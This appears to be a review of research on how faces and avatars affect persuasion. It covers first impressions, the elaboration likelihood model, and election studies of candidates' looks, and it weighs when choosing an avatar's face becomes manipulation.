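# Persuasion through appearance cues in multimodal AI systems and how to evaluate it

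## How a speaker's appearance can affect persuasion

People judge a message partly by their impression of the speaker. Unlike a human speaker, an AI system has no face of its own, so whoever deploys it can choose a face, voice, age, expression and clothes to go with any text. This raises the question of whether the choice of speaker makes the same words more persuasive, and by how much. Psychologists have studied parts of this question for decades, mostly with photographs, advertisements and political candidates.

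Suppose a bank gives four groups of customers the same short message, advising them to move savings into an account that pays a higher rate but locks the money away for a year. One group reads the message, a second hears it in a synthetic voice, and the other two watch a computer-generated presenter say it in that voice, with a different face for each group. Readers and viewers could end up with different opinions for several reasons. Readers set their own pace and can reread the sentence about the lock-in. A moving face may hold viewers' attention for longer or draw it away from the figures, and viewers may believe that a person is talking. Nearly all of these factors are the same for the two groups of viewers. If the bank assigned customers to groups at random and the two groups' opinions differ by more than chance would produce, the face caused the difference.

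*Modality* is the form in which a message arrives: text, audio, still image, video or live avatar. An *avatar* is a computer-generated speaker with a visible face or body, recorded or live. An *appearance cue* is a perceptible feature of a speaker, such as face, expression, movement, dress or voice, that is not itself an argument for the speaker's claim. A *trait impression* is a judgment of a stranger's character, such as trustworthiness or competence, based on appearance. The *persuasive effect* of a message is the change it causes in belief, attitude or behaviour, measured against a control group. The *cue effect* is the difference in persuasive effect between two versions of a speaker who says the same words. The bank can estimate the cue effect from its two avatar groups alone, but it needs a fifth group that gets no message to learn whether either avatar persuaded anybody.

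### What systems can generate in 2026

The bank could make all of these versions with existing products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes voice models that listen and speak at the same time, say "mhmm" while the user talks, and use one of nine preset voices. More than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features. For recorded video, Google now lets anyone make a free avatar of themselves from a selfie and a short voice recording, according to gen-ai.news' *Anyone can create a personal avatar of themselves in Google Vids* (2026). Google also gave its conversational model a live animated face that moves in time with its speech, as gen-ai.news reported in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar* (2026).

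Some live avatars can briefly pass for people. Tavus, an avatar company, found in *Griffin* that 48% of people who talked to its system on live video calls thought it was a real person. The calls lasted one minute, and earlier systems had reached about 2%, according to gen-ai.news' *Nearly half of test subjects mistook Tavus' AI video avatar* (2026). The 48% figure doesn't measure whether the avatar changed anyone's mind.

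Operators can now change a speaker's face separately from the words and voice, which is useful to anyone who wants to study or exploit the effect of faces. *AVTR-1* (Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a live avatar with downloadable model weights that runs in real time on consumer graphics cards. It takes speech from an outside voice agent, predicts head and facial movement from the audio of both participants, and renders that movement on a face from a single source image. The movement stays roughly the same when the face is changed, though a new picture may alter it slightly because the motion model also receives a numerical description of the source face. *Avatar Forcing* (2026) presents an avatar that reacts to the user's speech, head movements and expressions with a delay of about half a second. Another system, included in *UUBench*'s (2026) overview of live digital humans,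 sustains the animation for about an hour with expressions that the operator can control.

### From appearance to behaviour

For a presenter's face to change what the bank's customers do with their money, it must first give them an impression of the presenter, such as honesty. That impression must then change their attitude to the account, and that attitude must change their behavior.

In the simplest model of this chain, every step is linear and appearance works only through the impression. The effect on behaviour is the product *a* × *b* × *c*, where *a* is the change in impression from one face to the other, *b* is the change in attitude per unit of impression, and *c* is the change in behaviour per unit of attitude. Even strong evidence that *a* is large doesn't show how large *b* and *c* are, and if either is zero, appearance has no effect on behaviour in this model. In real cases, a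 face might also affect behaviour in other ways, for example by keeping a customer watching long enough to hear the sentence that matters.

The first link, from appearance to impression, has the most evidence behind it. *Understanding trait impressions from faces* (Sutherland and Young, 2022) concludes that people form impressions of a stranger within a fraction of a second and tend to agree on them, but that these impressions have limited accuracy at best. Some of the cues are fairly fixed, such as age, sex and facial structure. Others change from moment to moment, such as expression, gaze and head tilt, and some lie outside the face, such as lighting, camera angle, glasses and clothes. Two photographs of the same person can give impressions as different as those given by photographs of two different people. A designer may therefore be able to make an avatar look more trustworthy by keeping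 the same face and changing its lighting and expression.

Sutherland and Young also list decisions that facial impressions predict, including consumer choices, online lending and death sentences. In lending and sentencing, though, the face belongs to the person being judged, so those results don't show that a speaker's face makes a claim more persuasive. A lender who distrusts a borrower's face is guessing, probably poorly, whether that borrower will repay. The bank's avatar only reads out the terms of an account, which pays the same rate whoever reads them. People may well use faces to choose between people without using a speaker's face to judge a claim.

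### The elaboration likelihood model

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) sets out the best-known theory of the second link in seven postulates. Its premise is that people want correct attitudes but cannot examine every message they meet. *Elaboration* is the extent to which someone scrutinises the arguments and relates them to what they already know. People elaborate more when the matter affects them, because they are more motivated, and less when distraction, missing background knowledge or a muddled message reduces their ability to do so.

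When motivation and ability are both high, people take the central route, and their attitude depends on the quality of the arguments. When either is low, they take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as an attractive or expert source. The routes are two ends of a continuum, and cues carry more relative weight as people scrutinise the arguments less. The model also predicts that attitudes formed through the central route last longer, resist counterarguments better and guide behaviour more. Petty and Cacioppo explain that someone who weighs five arguments draws on and strengthens their own knowledge of the subject five times, while someone who relies on a cue may do so only once.

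The face should therefore matter most to bank customers who have no savings to move or who are half listening. It can still matter when the stakes are high. A customer who has a great deal of money but does not understand interest rates is motivated to weigh the arguments but unable to do so, and according to the model may have to rely on the source instead. The attitude that a face produces should fade unless something keeps renewing it. For this reason, Petty and Cacioppo expected that advertisers would have to remind people constantly, and an avatar that a customer talks to every day would provide those reminders.

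In the elaboration likelihood model, a speaker's face can affect persuasion by serving as an argument, by acting as a peripheral cue, or by changing how much, or in which direction, people think about the message. Testing each face with both strong and weak arguments helps to tell these roles apart. A face that acts purely as a cue should make both versions of the message more persuasive. A face that makes people listen more carefully should make the strong version more persuasive and the weak one less so, because listeners notice its flaws.

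### An experiment with razors, and how to read its numbers

*Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) tested the model on 160 students, who looked through a booklet of twelve advertisements, including one for an invented disposable razor. Half the students expected to choose a razor as a gift and read that the product would soon be on sale in their city (high involvement). The others expected to choose toothpaste and read that the razor was going on sale far away (low involvement). The razor advertisement gave either strong or weak reasons to buy and showed either two famous athletes or two average-looking Californians. Students then rated the razor on scales from −4 to +4.

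Averaging the published results over strong and weak arguments, and taking the planned 20 students in each of the eight cells, gives these figures:

| | Ordinary endorsers | Famous endorsers | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low involvement | 0.42 | 1.53 | 1.11 | 0.31 to 1.91 |
| High involvement | 0.44 | 0.22 | −0.22 | −0.85 to 0.41 |

A difference of 1.11 points is hard to interpret without knowing the scale, so researchers often divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary around their average. Here the standard deviation was about 1.82 points, so the effect was 1.11 / 1.82, or 0.61 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average student who saw the athletes liked the razor more than about 73% of those who saw the ordinary endorsers. A drawback of this measure is that the same difference in points looks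 larger when the audience's opinions are more alike.

The confidence interval expresses the uncertainty from questioning only some people. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. With 40 students per group, the margin is 1.96 × 1.82 × √(1/40 + 1/40), or about 0.80 points either way. The interval for low involvement excludes zero but runs from a slight effect to a very large one. The interval for high involvement includes both zero and a rise of 0.4 points, so the data don't rule out a modest effect of the endorsers on highly involved people. To estimate a cue effect to within a tenth of a standard deviation, a study needs roughly 770 people for each version of the speaker.

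For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers usually report percentage points. Under low involvement, 52% of students who saw the ordinary endorsers remembered that there had been a razor advertisement, against 75% of those who saw the athletes. That is a rise of 23 percentage points, or 44% in relative terms, with an interval from about 2.5 to 43.5 points. (Memory is a poor stand-in for persuasion: in this experiment recall had no correlation with attitudes.)

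Students in this experiment liked the athletes more than the Californians, 6.06 against 3.64 on an eleven-point scale, but under high involvement the endorsers made no detectable difference to how students rated the razor. Under low involvement, the endorsers changed the rating but had no significant effect on how likely students said they were to buy the razor. Strong arguments raised that stated likelihood, which is not the same as an actual purchase.

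The study is only indirect evidence about faces. The athletes were famous as well as likeable, and the headline changed with the endorsers, from "Professional Athletes Agree" to "Bakersfield, California Agrees". An earlier shampoo experiment, which Petty and colleagues describe in the same article, did vary physical attractiveness and found that the endorsers' looks mattered equally under high and low involvement. The researchers had not expected this, and suggested afterwards that good hair is a relevant argument for a shampoo. That is plausible, but any feature can be called an argument in hindsight, so the model can easily be made to fit an unexpected result. For avatars, it is safer to decide before the experiment whether a face is relevant to the claim.

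### Persuasion and manipulation

Suppose a bank tries twenty faces for its AI assistant and keeps the one that gets the most customers to sign up. Whether the bank has manipulated them depends on the definition. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines rational persuasion as influence through facts, reasons and evidence, which succeeds only if these hold up to the person's scrutiny. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting mental shortcuts. The face gives customers no reason to open an account, so its influence is not rational persuasion. But it doesn't change the arguments, and customers are still free to weigh them.

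Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation that would decide the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. A pleasant face is hard to describe as pressure. Bypassing reason is a better description, since customers see the face but may not notice how it affects their opinion of the bank account. But if every non-rational influence bypasses reason, so does dressing up for a job interview, which hardly anyone would call manipulation. Under the trickery definition, manipulation means inducing a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an unwarranted feeling. An honest-looking avatar fits that definition if it makes the bank seem more reliable than it is, but fits less well if the bank deserves the trust.

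An avatar must have some face, but that does not justify searching for the one that best gets customers to continue past the sentence about the lock-in. The bank might reply that every face has some influence, much as defenders of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, argue that a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this argument with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door.

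Both routes of the elaboration likelihood model can involve either legitimate persuasion or manipulation. A liar who cites detailed false statistics works through the central route, while a patient who trusts a qualified doctor without following the explanation is sensibly using a peripheral cue. An experiment with two avatars can measure how much a face influences people, but calling that influence manipulation also requires knowing why the company using the avatar chose that face and whether the impression it gives is true.

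## Laboratory studies of first impressions from faces

Psychologists usually measure first impressions by showing people photographs of strangers and asking them to rate traits such as trustworthiness, often on a scale from 1 to 7. The speed, agreement and accuracy of these ratings are easy to confuse. Speed is how little time someone needs to see a face to form an impression. Agreement is how closely different people's impressions of the same face match, and accuracy is how well an impression matches the stranger's real character. Speed and agreement don't establish accuracy, because many people can instantly form the same wrong impression.

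### How quickly impressions form

In *First impressions*, Willis and Todorov (2006) ran five experiments, one each on attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence and aggressiveness. Participants judged unfamiliar faces after seeing them for 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds, and the researchers compared these judgments with those that other people had made without a time limit. Judgments made after 100 milliseconds already correlated highly with the untimed ones, and longer viewing did not significantly raise the correlation for any trait.

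When viewing time increased from 100 to 500 milliseconds, judgments became more negative, and participants answered faster and with more confidence. From 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, the judgments hardly changed, but confidence in some of them kept rising.

People can form first impressions of a face after seeing it for only 33 milliseconds. South Palomares and Young (2017), in *Facial First Impressions of Partner Preference Traits*, showed 30 students everyday photographs from the internet for 33, 100 or 500 milliseconds. A scrambled version then replaced each photograph to stop participants from processing it further. At 33 milliseconds, participants' ratings of trustworthiness, status and attractiveness already correlated with the average ratings of people who had unlimited time. The correlations were modestly stronger at 100 milliseconds but did not increase further at 500. Todorov, Pakrashi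 and Oosterhof (2009) found a similar pattern for trustworthiness, with improvement up to 167 milliseconds.

Researchers describe the 33-millisecond result as "above chance", meaning that participants' ratings matched other people's ratings better than random answers would. The result doesn't show that people can spot an honest person that quickly, because nobody checked whether the people in the photographs were trustworthy.

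People also seem to register how trustworthy a face looks when nobody has asked them to. *Face evaluation* (Todorov, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants watched faces flash up six times a second while looking for colour changes in a small cross. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a distinct response to occasional faces that looked more or less trustworthy than the rest. A bank customer trying to concentrate on interest rates may therefore still react to the presenter's face, although a brain response does not by itself show that the customer's opinion has changed.

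### Valence and dominance

Ratings of different traits overlap heavily, so a face that looks responsible to most people usually looks trustworthy to them too. In *The functional basis of face evaluation*, Oosterhof and Todorov (2008) tried to find out how many separate judgments underlie these ratings. They asked 55 people to describe faces in their own words and sorted the more than 1,100 descriptions by trait. Fourteen traits covered 68% of the descriptions. The researchers added dominance, which was important in earlier theories, and had 327 people rate expressionless faces on these traits. They then dropped two traits on which raters hardly agreed, leaving thirteen.

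Next they averaged the ratings of each face and applied principal components analysis, a method of summarising many overlapping measures with a few new ones. Let *z*₁ to *z*₁₃ be a face's average ratings on the thirteen traits, rescaled so that each trait has the same spread. The first component is the weighted sum

*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₃*z*₁₃

that varies most from face to face, among all sets of weights whose squares add up to 1. The second component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first.

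The first component accounted for 63.3% of the variance in the average ratings. All favourable traits had positive weights on it and all unfavourable traits had negative weights, so Oosterhof and Todorov called it *valence*, roughly how good or bad a person looks. The second accounted for 18.3%, and they called it *dominance* because dominance, aggressiveness and confidence had the largest weights. When they repeated the analysis without the trustworthiness and dominance ratings, trustworthiness still correlated at 0.92 with the first component, and dominance at 0.87 with the second.

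Because of that 0.92 correlation, many researchers use trustworthiness ratings to measure the whole impression, but a high rating may mean little more than that a face looks pleasant. Sutherland and Young point to a study by Lin and colleagues in which participants first read a definition of a trustworthy person as someone reliably honest and truthful. Their trustworthiness ratings were no longer strongly related to the main dimension, which in that study was warmth. Customers could find a presenter likeable without thinking she is honest, and her perceived honesty probably matters more for persuasion.

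Oosterhof and Todorov also used a computer model of face shape to exaggerate the features behind each judgment. Exaggerating trustworthiness made neutral faces look happy, and exaggerating untrustworthiness made them look angry. Faces with exaggerated dominance looked more masculine and mature. The researchers concluded that people overgeneralise from useful signals. It makes sense to avoid somebody who is angry, but people also become wary of somebody whose resting face resembles an angry one.

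Jones, DeBruine and colleagues repeated the rating study in 2021 with more than 11,000 participants in 11 world regions. The original analysis, which forces the dimensions to be uncorrelated, produced valence and dominance across the regions. The regions differed much more under a method that allows the dimensions to correlate. The two-dimension model is therefore partly a product of the statistical method.

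The trustworthiness ratings themselves were more stable across regions. Todorov, Oh and colleagues compared the average ratings from every pair of regions in these data and found correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. A face that most people in one region find trustworthy will probably look fairly trustworthy to the average person elsewhere.

The number of dimensions also depends on which faces and traits researchers include. According to Sutherland and Young, studies find between two and four, which together account for about 70% to 80% of the variance. Photographs of people of varied ages tend to produce an extra dimension of youthful attractiveness. Some studies also separate dominance (physical power) from competence. This distinction matters for avatars because people generally welcome a speaker who looks competent but can judge a speaker, especially a woman, negatively for looking dominant.

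### Agreement between individuals

Average ratings change little over time. Two groups who rated the same faces more than ten years apart produced averages that correlated at 0.88, as Todorov, Oh and colleagues report. Averages hide a great deal of disagreement, however, and so does the usual measure of agreement, Cronbach's alpha. Alpha is roughly the correlation to expect between the average ratings of two groups of the same size. If there are *k* raters, and the average correlation between two of them is *r*, then for ratings with equal spread

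α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

In South Palomares and Young's study, ten people rated the status of 1,000 faces, with an alpha of 0.81. That implies an average correlation (*r*) of about 0.30 between any two raters, so individual raters agreed only loosely. With a hundred such raters, alpha would rise to 0.98 even if pairs of raters agreed no more closely.

To find out how much of a rating depends on the face and how much on the person judging it, researchers ask people to rate the same faces more than once. They can then split each rating into parts:

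rating = overall average + face + rater + (rater × face) + noise.

The face term is the part of the impression that everyone shares. The rater term is a person's general level of trust, since some people trust almost everybody and others almost nobody. The rater × face term is personal taste, as when two people disagree about whether Anna or Beth is more trustworthy. Noise is whatever changes when the same person rates the same face again.

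According to Todorov, Oh and colleagues, differences between faces that raters agree on account for less than 10% of the variance in trustworthiness ratings, after removing noise. The rest comes from differences between raters, both in how trusting they are in general and in their personal taste in faces. The shared part is larger than the individual part only for simpler judgments, such as age and masculinity. These results are compatible with the 63.3% reported by Oosterhof and Todorov, who averaged ratings across raters before their analysis, which removed most of the personal taste.

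Even a shared part of less than 10% could be worth exploiting. Suppose that the share is exactly 10% and that faces follow a bell curve. The standard deviation of the shared part is then √0.10 times that of all repeatable ratings. The best of twenty random faces is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A bank that knew the shared ratings and used the best of twenty faces could expect its presenter's trustworthiness rating to be about 0.59 standard deviations (1.87 × √0.10) higher than with a random face. Many customers would still have trusted one of the other nineteen more, so a system that chose a face for each viewer could do better.

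### Accuracy, and why it matters for persuasion

Agreement between raters limits how accurate their impressions can be, but it doesn't guarantee any accuracy. If each rater's impressions correlate at *ρ* with the truth, and their errors are independent, two raters will correlate with each other at *ρ*². The status raters correlated with each other at about 0.30, so their average accuracy could have been at most √0.30, or about 0.55. It could also have been zero, if they shared a mistaken idea of what a high-status person looks like.

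*Dynamic facial trustworthiness perception in real-time social contexts* (Qi and He, 2025) analysed data from a card game that directly tests whether people can tell from a face when to believe someone. In each round, a player saw a number and either reported it truthfully to an observer or lied. Before the report, the observer watched live video of the player's face for three seconds. Observers judged correctly 49.82% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The results from 23 observers imply a 95% confidence interval of 48.6% to 51.0%, so seeing the face gave them an advantage of about one percentage point at best. The game is weaker evidence about whether faces reveal lasting character, because the lies were trivial and the researchers told the player whether to lie on half of the trials.

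Accuracy matters for persuasion because it determines whether a listener has any reason to rely on a face. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a speaker is honest, once a listener has seen the face, are

odds before seeing the face × P(face | honest) / P(face | dishonest).

If honest and dishonest speakers are equally likely to have a trustworthy-looking face, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the listener should believe exactly what she would have believed without seeing it. Any effect the face has on her belief is then a mistake, because it makes false claims more convincing as well as true ones. Looking longer may not help, because extra viewing time made Willis and Todorov's participants more confident without changing their judgments much.

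An avatar's face may be even worse evidence of character than a human speaker's, which could in principle have some slight connection with character, because an operator can give an avatar any face. Dishonest operators have at least as much reason as honest ones to look for a trustworthy-looking face. If the dishonest ones search harder, the ratio falls below 1, and an honest-looking avatar becomes a reason for suspicion.

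### How people learn these impressions

Some psychologists take the speed with which people form first impressions as a sign that these impressions are partly innate. Others think people learn them from those they meet and from stories in which villains look different from heroes. Lee, Flavell and colleagues (2021), in *Spontaneous first impressions emerge from brief training*, tested how much people could learn in a single session. They used Greebles, computer-generated objects that come in visually distinct "families" and differ from one another about as much as faces do. Participants had no previous experience with Greebles, so any impression of a Greeble's character had to come from the experiment.

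On each training trial, 40 participants saw a Greeble from each of two families and read about something one of them had done, such as sharing nuts with a hungry Greeble or throwing eggs at one. They guessed which Greeble was responsible and then learned the answer. One family always behaved well and the other badly, though nobody told participants that there were families. Afterwards they rated how nice individual Greebles were, including some they had never seen.

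After 72 trials, participants rated unfamiliar members of the good family as much nicer than unfamiliar members of the bad one. The average gap was 1.30 times its standard deviation across participants. This ratio was 1.16 in a second group, which had only 36 trials, and 0.67 in a third group, which also had 36 trials but saw each test Greeble for only 100 milliseconds. People can therefore learn an impression within one session and then form it after a very brief look, so speed is poor evidence that an impression is innate. However, participants had just learned a rule about who was nice and may have knowingly applied it in their ratings. Lee and colleagues also note that their results do not rule out some innate impressions.

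In two further experiments, one visual feature predicted trustworthiness and another independently predicted competence. The 128 participants in each experiment learned both rules, but they rated competent Greebles as somewhat more trustworthy, and trustworthy ones as somewhat more competent. The experiments did not include avatars, but if avatars work the same way, a company could make its assistant seem more honest just by having it perform well, and that trust might spread to other assistants that look similar.

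Babies who look longer at trustworthy-looking faces may simply prefer faces that seem to be smiling. Two research groups found this looking preference in infants aged six to eight months, which seemed to suggest that first impressions of trustworthiness have an innate origin. Both groups used supposedly neutral faces from Oosterhof and Todorov's computer-generated set. In *Preferential looking studies of trustworthiness detection confound structural and expressive cues*, Eggleston, Tsantani and colleagues (2022) asked 100 adults to rate the emotions in one group's nine faces on scales from 0 to 100. The trustworthy faces scored 43 for happiness and 8 for anger, while the untrustworthy ones scored 9 for happiness and 37 for anger.

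This is also a problem for persuasion experiments that use faces from the same set. If a "trustworthy" presenter sells more bank accounts than an "untrustworthy" one, the reason may be a faint smile, which the bank could add to any face.

### When faces and bodies move

Most of this research uses still photographs, whereas a live avatar moves. In *First Impressions From Faces in Dynamic Approach–Avoidance Contexts*, Trifonova, McCall and colleagues (2024) first checked whether impressions of photographs carry over to avatars. They asked 48 people to rate photographs of 120 volunteers and avatars made from three-dimensional scans of the same volunteers. The average ratings of the photographs and the avatars correlated at about 0.70 for both trustworthiness and dominance. The avatars were rated less trustworthy than the photographs on average (3.62 versus 4.16 on a seven-point scale), with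 no detectable difference in dominance.

In the next experiments, full-body avatars walked through a virtual airport. An avatar that walked towards the viewer for a second and a half looked more dominant than a still image of the same avatar, whether the still showed it near or far away. In another version, some avatars turned aside after about a second, as if to walk past, and viewers rated these as less dominant than the ones that kept approaching. The movement was the same until the turn, so viewers must have adjusted their impressions during the last half-second.

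The avatar also seemed more dominant when it stood still and the camera moved towards it, and less dominant when avatar and viewer moved apart. A designer might therefore make a presenter seem more dominant with a slow zoom, without altering the face. Results for trustworthiness were less consistent. Walking avatars generally seemed more trustworthy than still ones, perhaps because movement made them look more human, but whether they approached the viewer or walked past made no detectable difference. The effects were modest. The avatars did not speak, so these experiments do not show how lip movements, nods and changing expressions affect an impression.

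To look for signs of a developing impression, Qi and He compared the card-game observers' brain activity on trials where they went on to believe the player with trials where they did not. The size of the brain responses didn't differ, but the relative timing of signals from the left and right sides of the head did, from about 800 milliseconds until the end of the three-second video. This may mean that people keep judging a live face well after the first glance. The researchers ran their follow-up tests on the one pair of electrodes, out of twelve, that had shown the clearest difference, which makes a chance finding more likely. They had no recordings of the players' faces, so they could not identify what the observers had reacted to.

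The avatar results are stronger evidence that impressions can change within seconds, and they are compatible with Willis and Todorov's results. A photograph shows viewers nothing new after the first tenth of a second, so there is little reason for their impression to change. A presenter who talks for two minutes shows new expressions and gestures throughout, so ratings of a single frame may be a poor guide to viewers' final impression.

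### What ratings cannot show about persuasion

In a typical rating study, participants judge a stranger who makes no claim or request. The results therefore show only how appearance affects impressions, not whether those impressions affect persuasion.

The rating task probably exaggerates how much faces matter in other settings. Raters are explicitly told to judge character from dozens or even hundreds of faces in a row, with little else to go on. A bank customer, for example, sees one presenter's face, with no others to compare it to, and also hears about an interest rate and a lock-in period.

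The card game is closer to persuasion because the player made a claim and the observer had to decide whether to believe it. But the researchers did not vary the players' faces while keeping everything else the same, so a cue effect cannot be estimated from the game.

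## Election studies of faces and votes

Elections are the best-studied case in which first impressions of faces correlate with real decisions. Most voters have never met the candidates, and officials count the votes, so researchers can ask strangers to rate the candidates' photographs and compare the ratings with the results.

### Competent-looking candidates win more often

In 2005, Alexander Todorov and three colleagues at Princeton University published the best-known of these comparisons. They showed people black-and-white photographs of the winner and the runner-up in US congressional races and asked which looked more competent. If a participant recognised either face, the researchers discarded the answer. The candidate who looked more competent won 71.6% of 95 Senate races (95% confidence interval about 63% to 81%) and 66.8% of 600 House races (about 63% to 71%), where guessing would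 give 50%. Judgments collected before the 2004 elections were as accurate as those for earlier elections.

Apparent competence also correlated with the margin of victory in Senate races (r = 0.44), accounting for about 19% of the variance. When participants saw each pair of faces for only one second, their judgments still matched the winner in 67.6% of Senate races.

The study found no sign that looking trustworthy helped candidates. The researchers had people rate candidates on seven traits, and the ratings fell into three groups: competence, trust and likeability. Competence correlated with the vote margin at 0.58, while the correlations for trust (−0.09) and likeability (−0.17) were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The published p-values imply that this comparison covered only about 30 races, so it can't rule out a modest effect of trustworthiness. The most persuasive impression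 probably also depends on the decision. Voters want someone who can do a job, whereas a bank's customers may care more about whether its presenter is honest.

When participants cast imaginary votes based only on the photographs, candidates who looked more competent tended to get more votes. Across races, the correlation with competence ratings was 0.83 for these votes and 0.56 for the real votes. Todorov and his colleagues concluded that what real voters knew about the candidates had weakened the effect of the faces.

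### Better-looking candidates run in closer races

People could pick 70% of winners from photographs even if looks decided none of the races, because parties choose their candidates and ambitious people choose when to run. In *Candidate Faces and Election Outcomes*, Atkinson, Enos and Hill (2009) estimated how competent 972 congressional candidates looked and found that the party out of office tends to run more competent-looking candidates in more competitive races.

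This can produce a correlation between faces and votes even if no voter ever sees a candidate. Suppose that half of all challengers run in hopeless races and get 30% of the vote, while the other half run in close races and get 48%, whatever they look like. If 30% of the challengers in hopeless races look more competent than the incumbent, compared with 60% in close races, the competent-looking challengers will average 42% of the vote and the others about 36.5%.

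More generally, if *β* is the true effect of a face on the vote, *γ* is the effect of a race's competitiveness, and *δ* is how much competitiveness rises with the quality of the face, a simple comparison of faces and votes measures

*β* + *γδ*.

After adjusting for competitiveness and voters' party loyalties, Atkinson and colleagues estimated that a Senate challenger's face changed support by about 4 percentage points among independents and 1 to 3 points among partisans. The challenger's face did not decide any of the 99 Senate elections they studied. They published a corrigendum in 2010, so these figures are best treated as approximate.

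Other measures of a candidate's strength also correlate with looks. *Looking the Part* (Lenz and Lawson, 2011) reports that in the 2006 Senate races, a candidate's advantage in apparent competence correlated at 0.59 with an advantage in campaign spending and at 0.56 with incumbency. Controlling for these differences can remove part of the effect of looks, because a senator's looks may have helped her win her first election and attract donors.

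The correlation also varies in size between countries. For *Do campaign posters trigger voting based on looks?* (2020), Herrmann and Shikano had Americans rate about 1,000 district candidates from Germany's 2009 election. The most attractive candidates received only about 1.2 percentage points more of the vote than the least attractive, and the evidence for an effect of apparent competence was inconclusive.

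### Voters who know little and watch a lot of television

Lenz and Lawson looked for a pattern that candidate selection would not easily produce. If people use faces because they have little other information, looks should matter most to voters who know little about politics but often see the candidates on television. The elaboration likelihood model leads to a similar prediction, since people who lack background knowledge are less able to weigh arguments.

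One study combined a large internet survey of how people intended to vote with competence ratings that 64 students had given to candidates in 35 races for governor and 29 for the Senate in 2006. About 10,000 respondents in each analysis had answered nine questions about their television viewing and 21 that measured political knowledge.

Among the least informed quarter of respondents, looks mattered more to those who watched a lot of television. When the share of raters who thought a candidate for governor looked more competent than the opponent was 10 percentage points higher, the candidate's support was 1.1 points higher among those who watched less television than average and 3.2 points higher among those who watched more. In Senate races, the figures were 4.0 and 5.5 points. Better-informed respondents showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

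The researchers then allowed for the candidates' experience, education, incumbency and spending, and for how competitive each race had looked a year earlier. For Senate races, this model gives the following gains in vote share for the same 10-point advantage in looks:

| | No television | Average viewing | Most viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informed quarter | 0.8 points | 2.0 points | 4.8 points |
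| Middle half | 0.8 points | 1.0 point | 1.3 points |

Differences of 10 points in the ratings were common, so the effect on the least informed viewers is large enough to matter. But the estimates are imprecise. In the simplest model, the 95% confidence interval for the extra effect of television on the least informed quarter only just excludes zero for each type of race.

Berggren, Jordahl and Poutvaara (2017), in *The right look*, regard this pattern as what one would expect if looks cause votes. Herrmann and Shikano disagree, because the news media may favour good-looking politicians. Other researchers have found that attractive members of Israel's parliament appear on television more often. People who watch a lot of television may therefore have heard more about good-looking candidates, and more favourable things about them, and could be voting on that information. Respondents chose how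 much television they watched, so the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

Herrmann and Shikano used campaign posters to study how candidates' attractiveness relates to votes. Local candidates in Germany don't appear on television, and their posters show little besides a name, a party and a face. Attractiveness was related to voters' choices only among candidates whose posters they remembered seeing. The researchers call this evidence tentative because some of their tests could not exclude a zero effect. People may also be more likely to remember the poster of a candidate they already like.

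### Ballots with photographs

Ruling out these explanations requires controlling who sees the faces. Ahler and colleagues (2017, *Face Value?*) ran two experiments just before real elections for various offices, randomly giving voters ballots with or without photographs of the candidates. The photographs increased the vote for the better-looking candidates.

Voters were randomly assigned to the two groups, and both groups chose between the same candidates. Candidate selection, campaign spending and favourable news coverage therefore cannot explain a difference in votes between the groups. The comparison may understate the total effect of looks, because some voters with plain ballots had presumably seen the candidates elsewhere.

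In general elections, the photographs influenced voters who knew little about politics but had no apparent effect on those who knew a lot. In primaries, they influenced even well-informed voters and strong partisans. This is probably because rivals in a primary often belong to the same party and hold similar views, so voters have less to base their choice on. Extensive political knowledge may not protect people from appearance cues if it doesn't help them tell the options apart.

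Some ballots carry photographs of the candidates. Carrion and Carroll studied one such case, Ecuador's 2019 municipal elections, in *The effects of candidate appearance on electoral success*. Lenz and Lawson cite an especially large gap in little-known British elections to urban development boards, where the ballots also had photographs. The candidates who looked best to raters had close to a 90% chance of winning, and their least appealing rivals had about a 10% chance. The photographs were not randomly assigned, so something other than appearance may explain part of the gap.

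The photo-ballot experiments randomised whether voters saw the candidates' faces, but did not alter the faces. A photograph reveals age, sex and ethnicity as well as apparent competence, and voters may have reacted to any of these. To find out which features matter, researchers have to change the face itself.

In *Face-to-face*, Landwehr and Wänke (2023) used image-editing software to make eight versions of each of eight faces, combining thinner or thicker eyebrows, a narrower or wider mouth, and less or more open eyes. When 396 people chose among four candidates on looks alone, wide mouths, open eyes and thin eyebrows attracted votes. Wide mouths and open eyes were also associated with success in Germany's 2009 election, but thin eyebrows were not, so a feature that attracts votes in an experiment may not help in a real election.

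Perceived trustworthiness and dominance statistically accounted for the effects of the mouth and eyes. Landwehr and Wänke measured these two traits instead of competence, so their result does not necessarily contradict the Princeton finding that only competence mattered. A face that looked more trustworthy may also have looked more competent, and their analysis could not separate the effects of the two impressions on votes.

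### Blending voters' faces into candidates' faces

In the studies discussed so far, the same face was an advantage with every voter. Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008), in *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, tested whether a candidate could gain by looking different to each voter. Psychologists had long known that people are drawn to others who resemble them. In three studies over three years, the researchers used software to morph politicians' faces so that they subtly resembled those of more than 1,000 voters across the United States.

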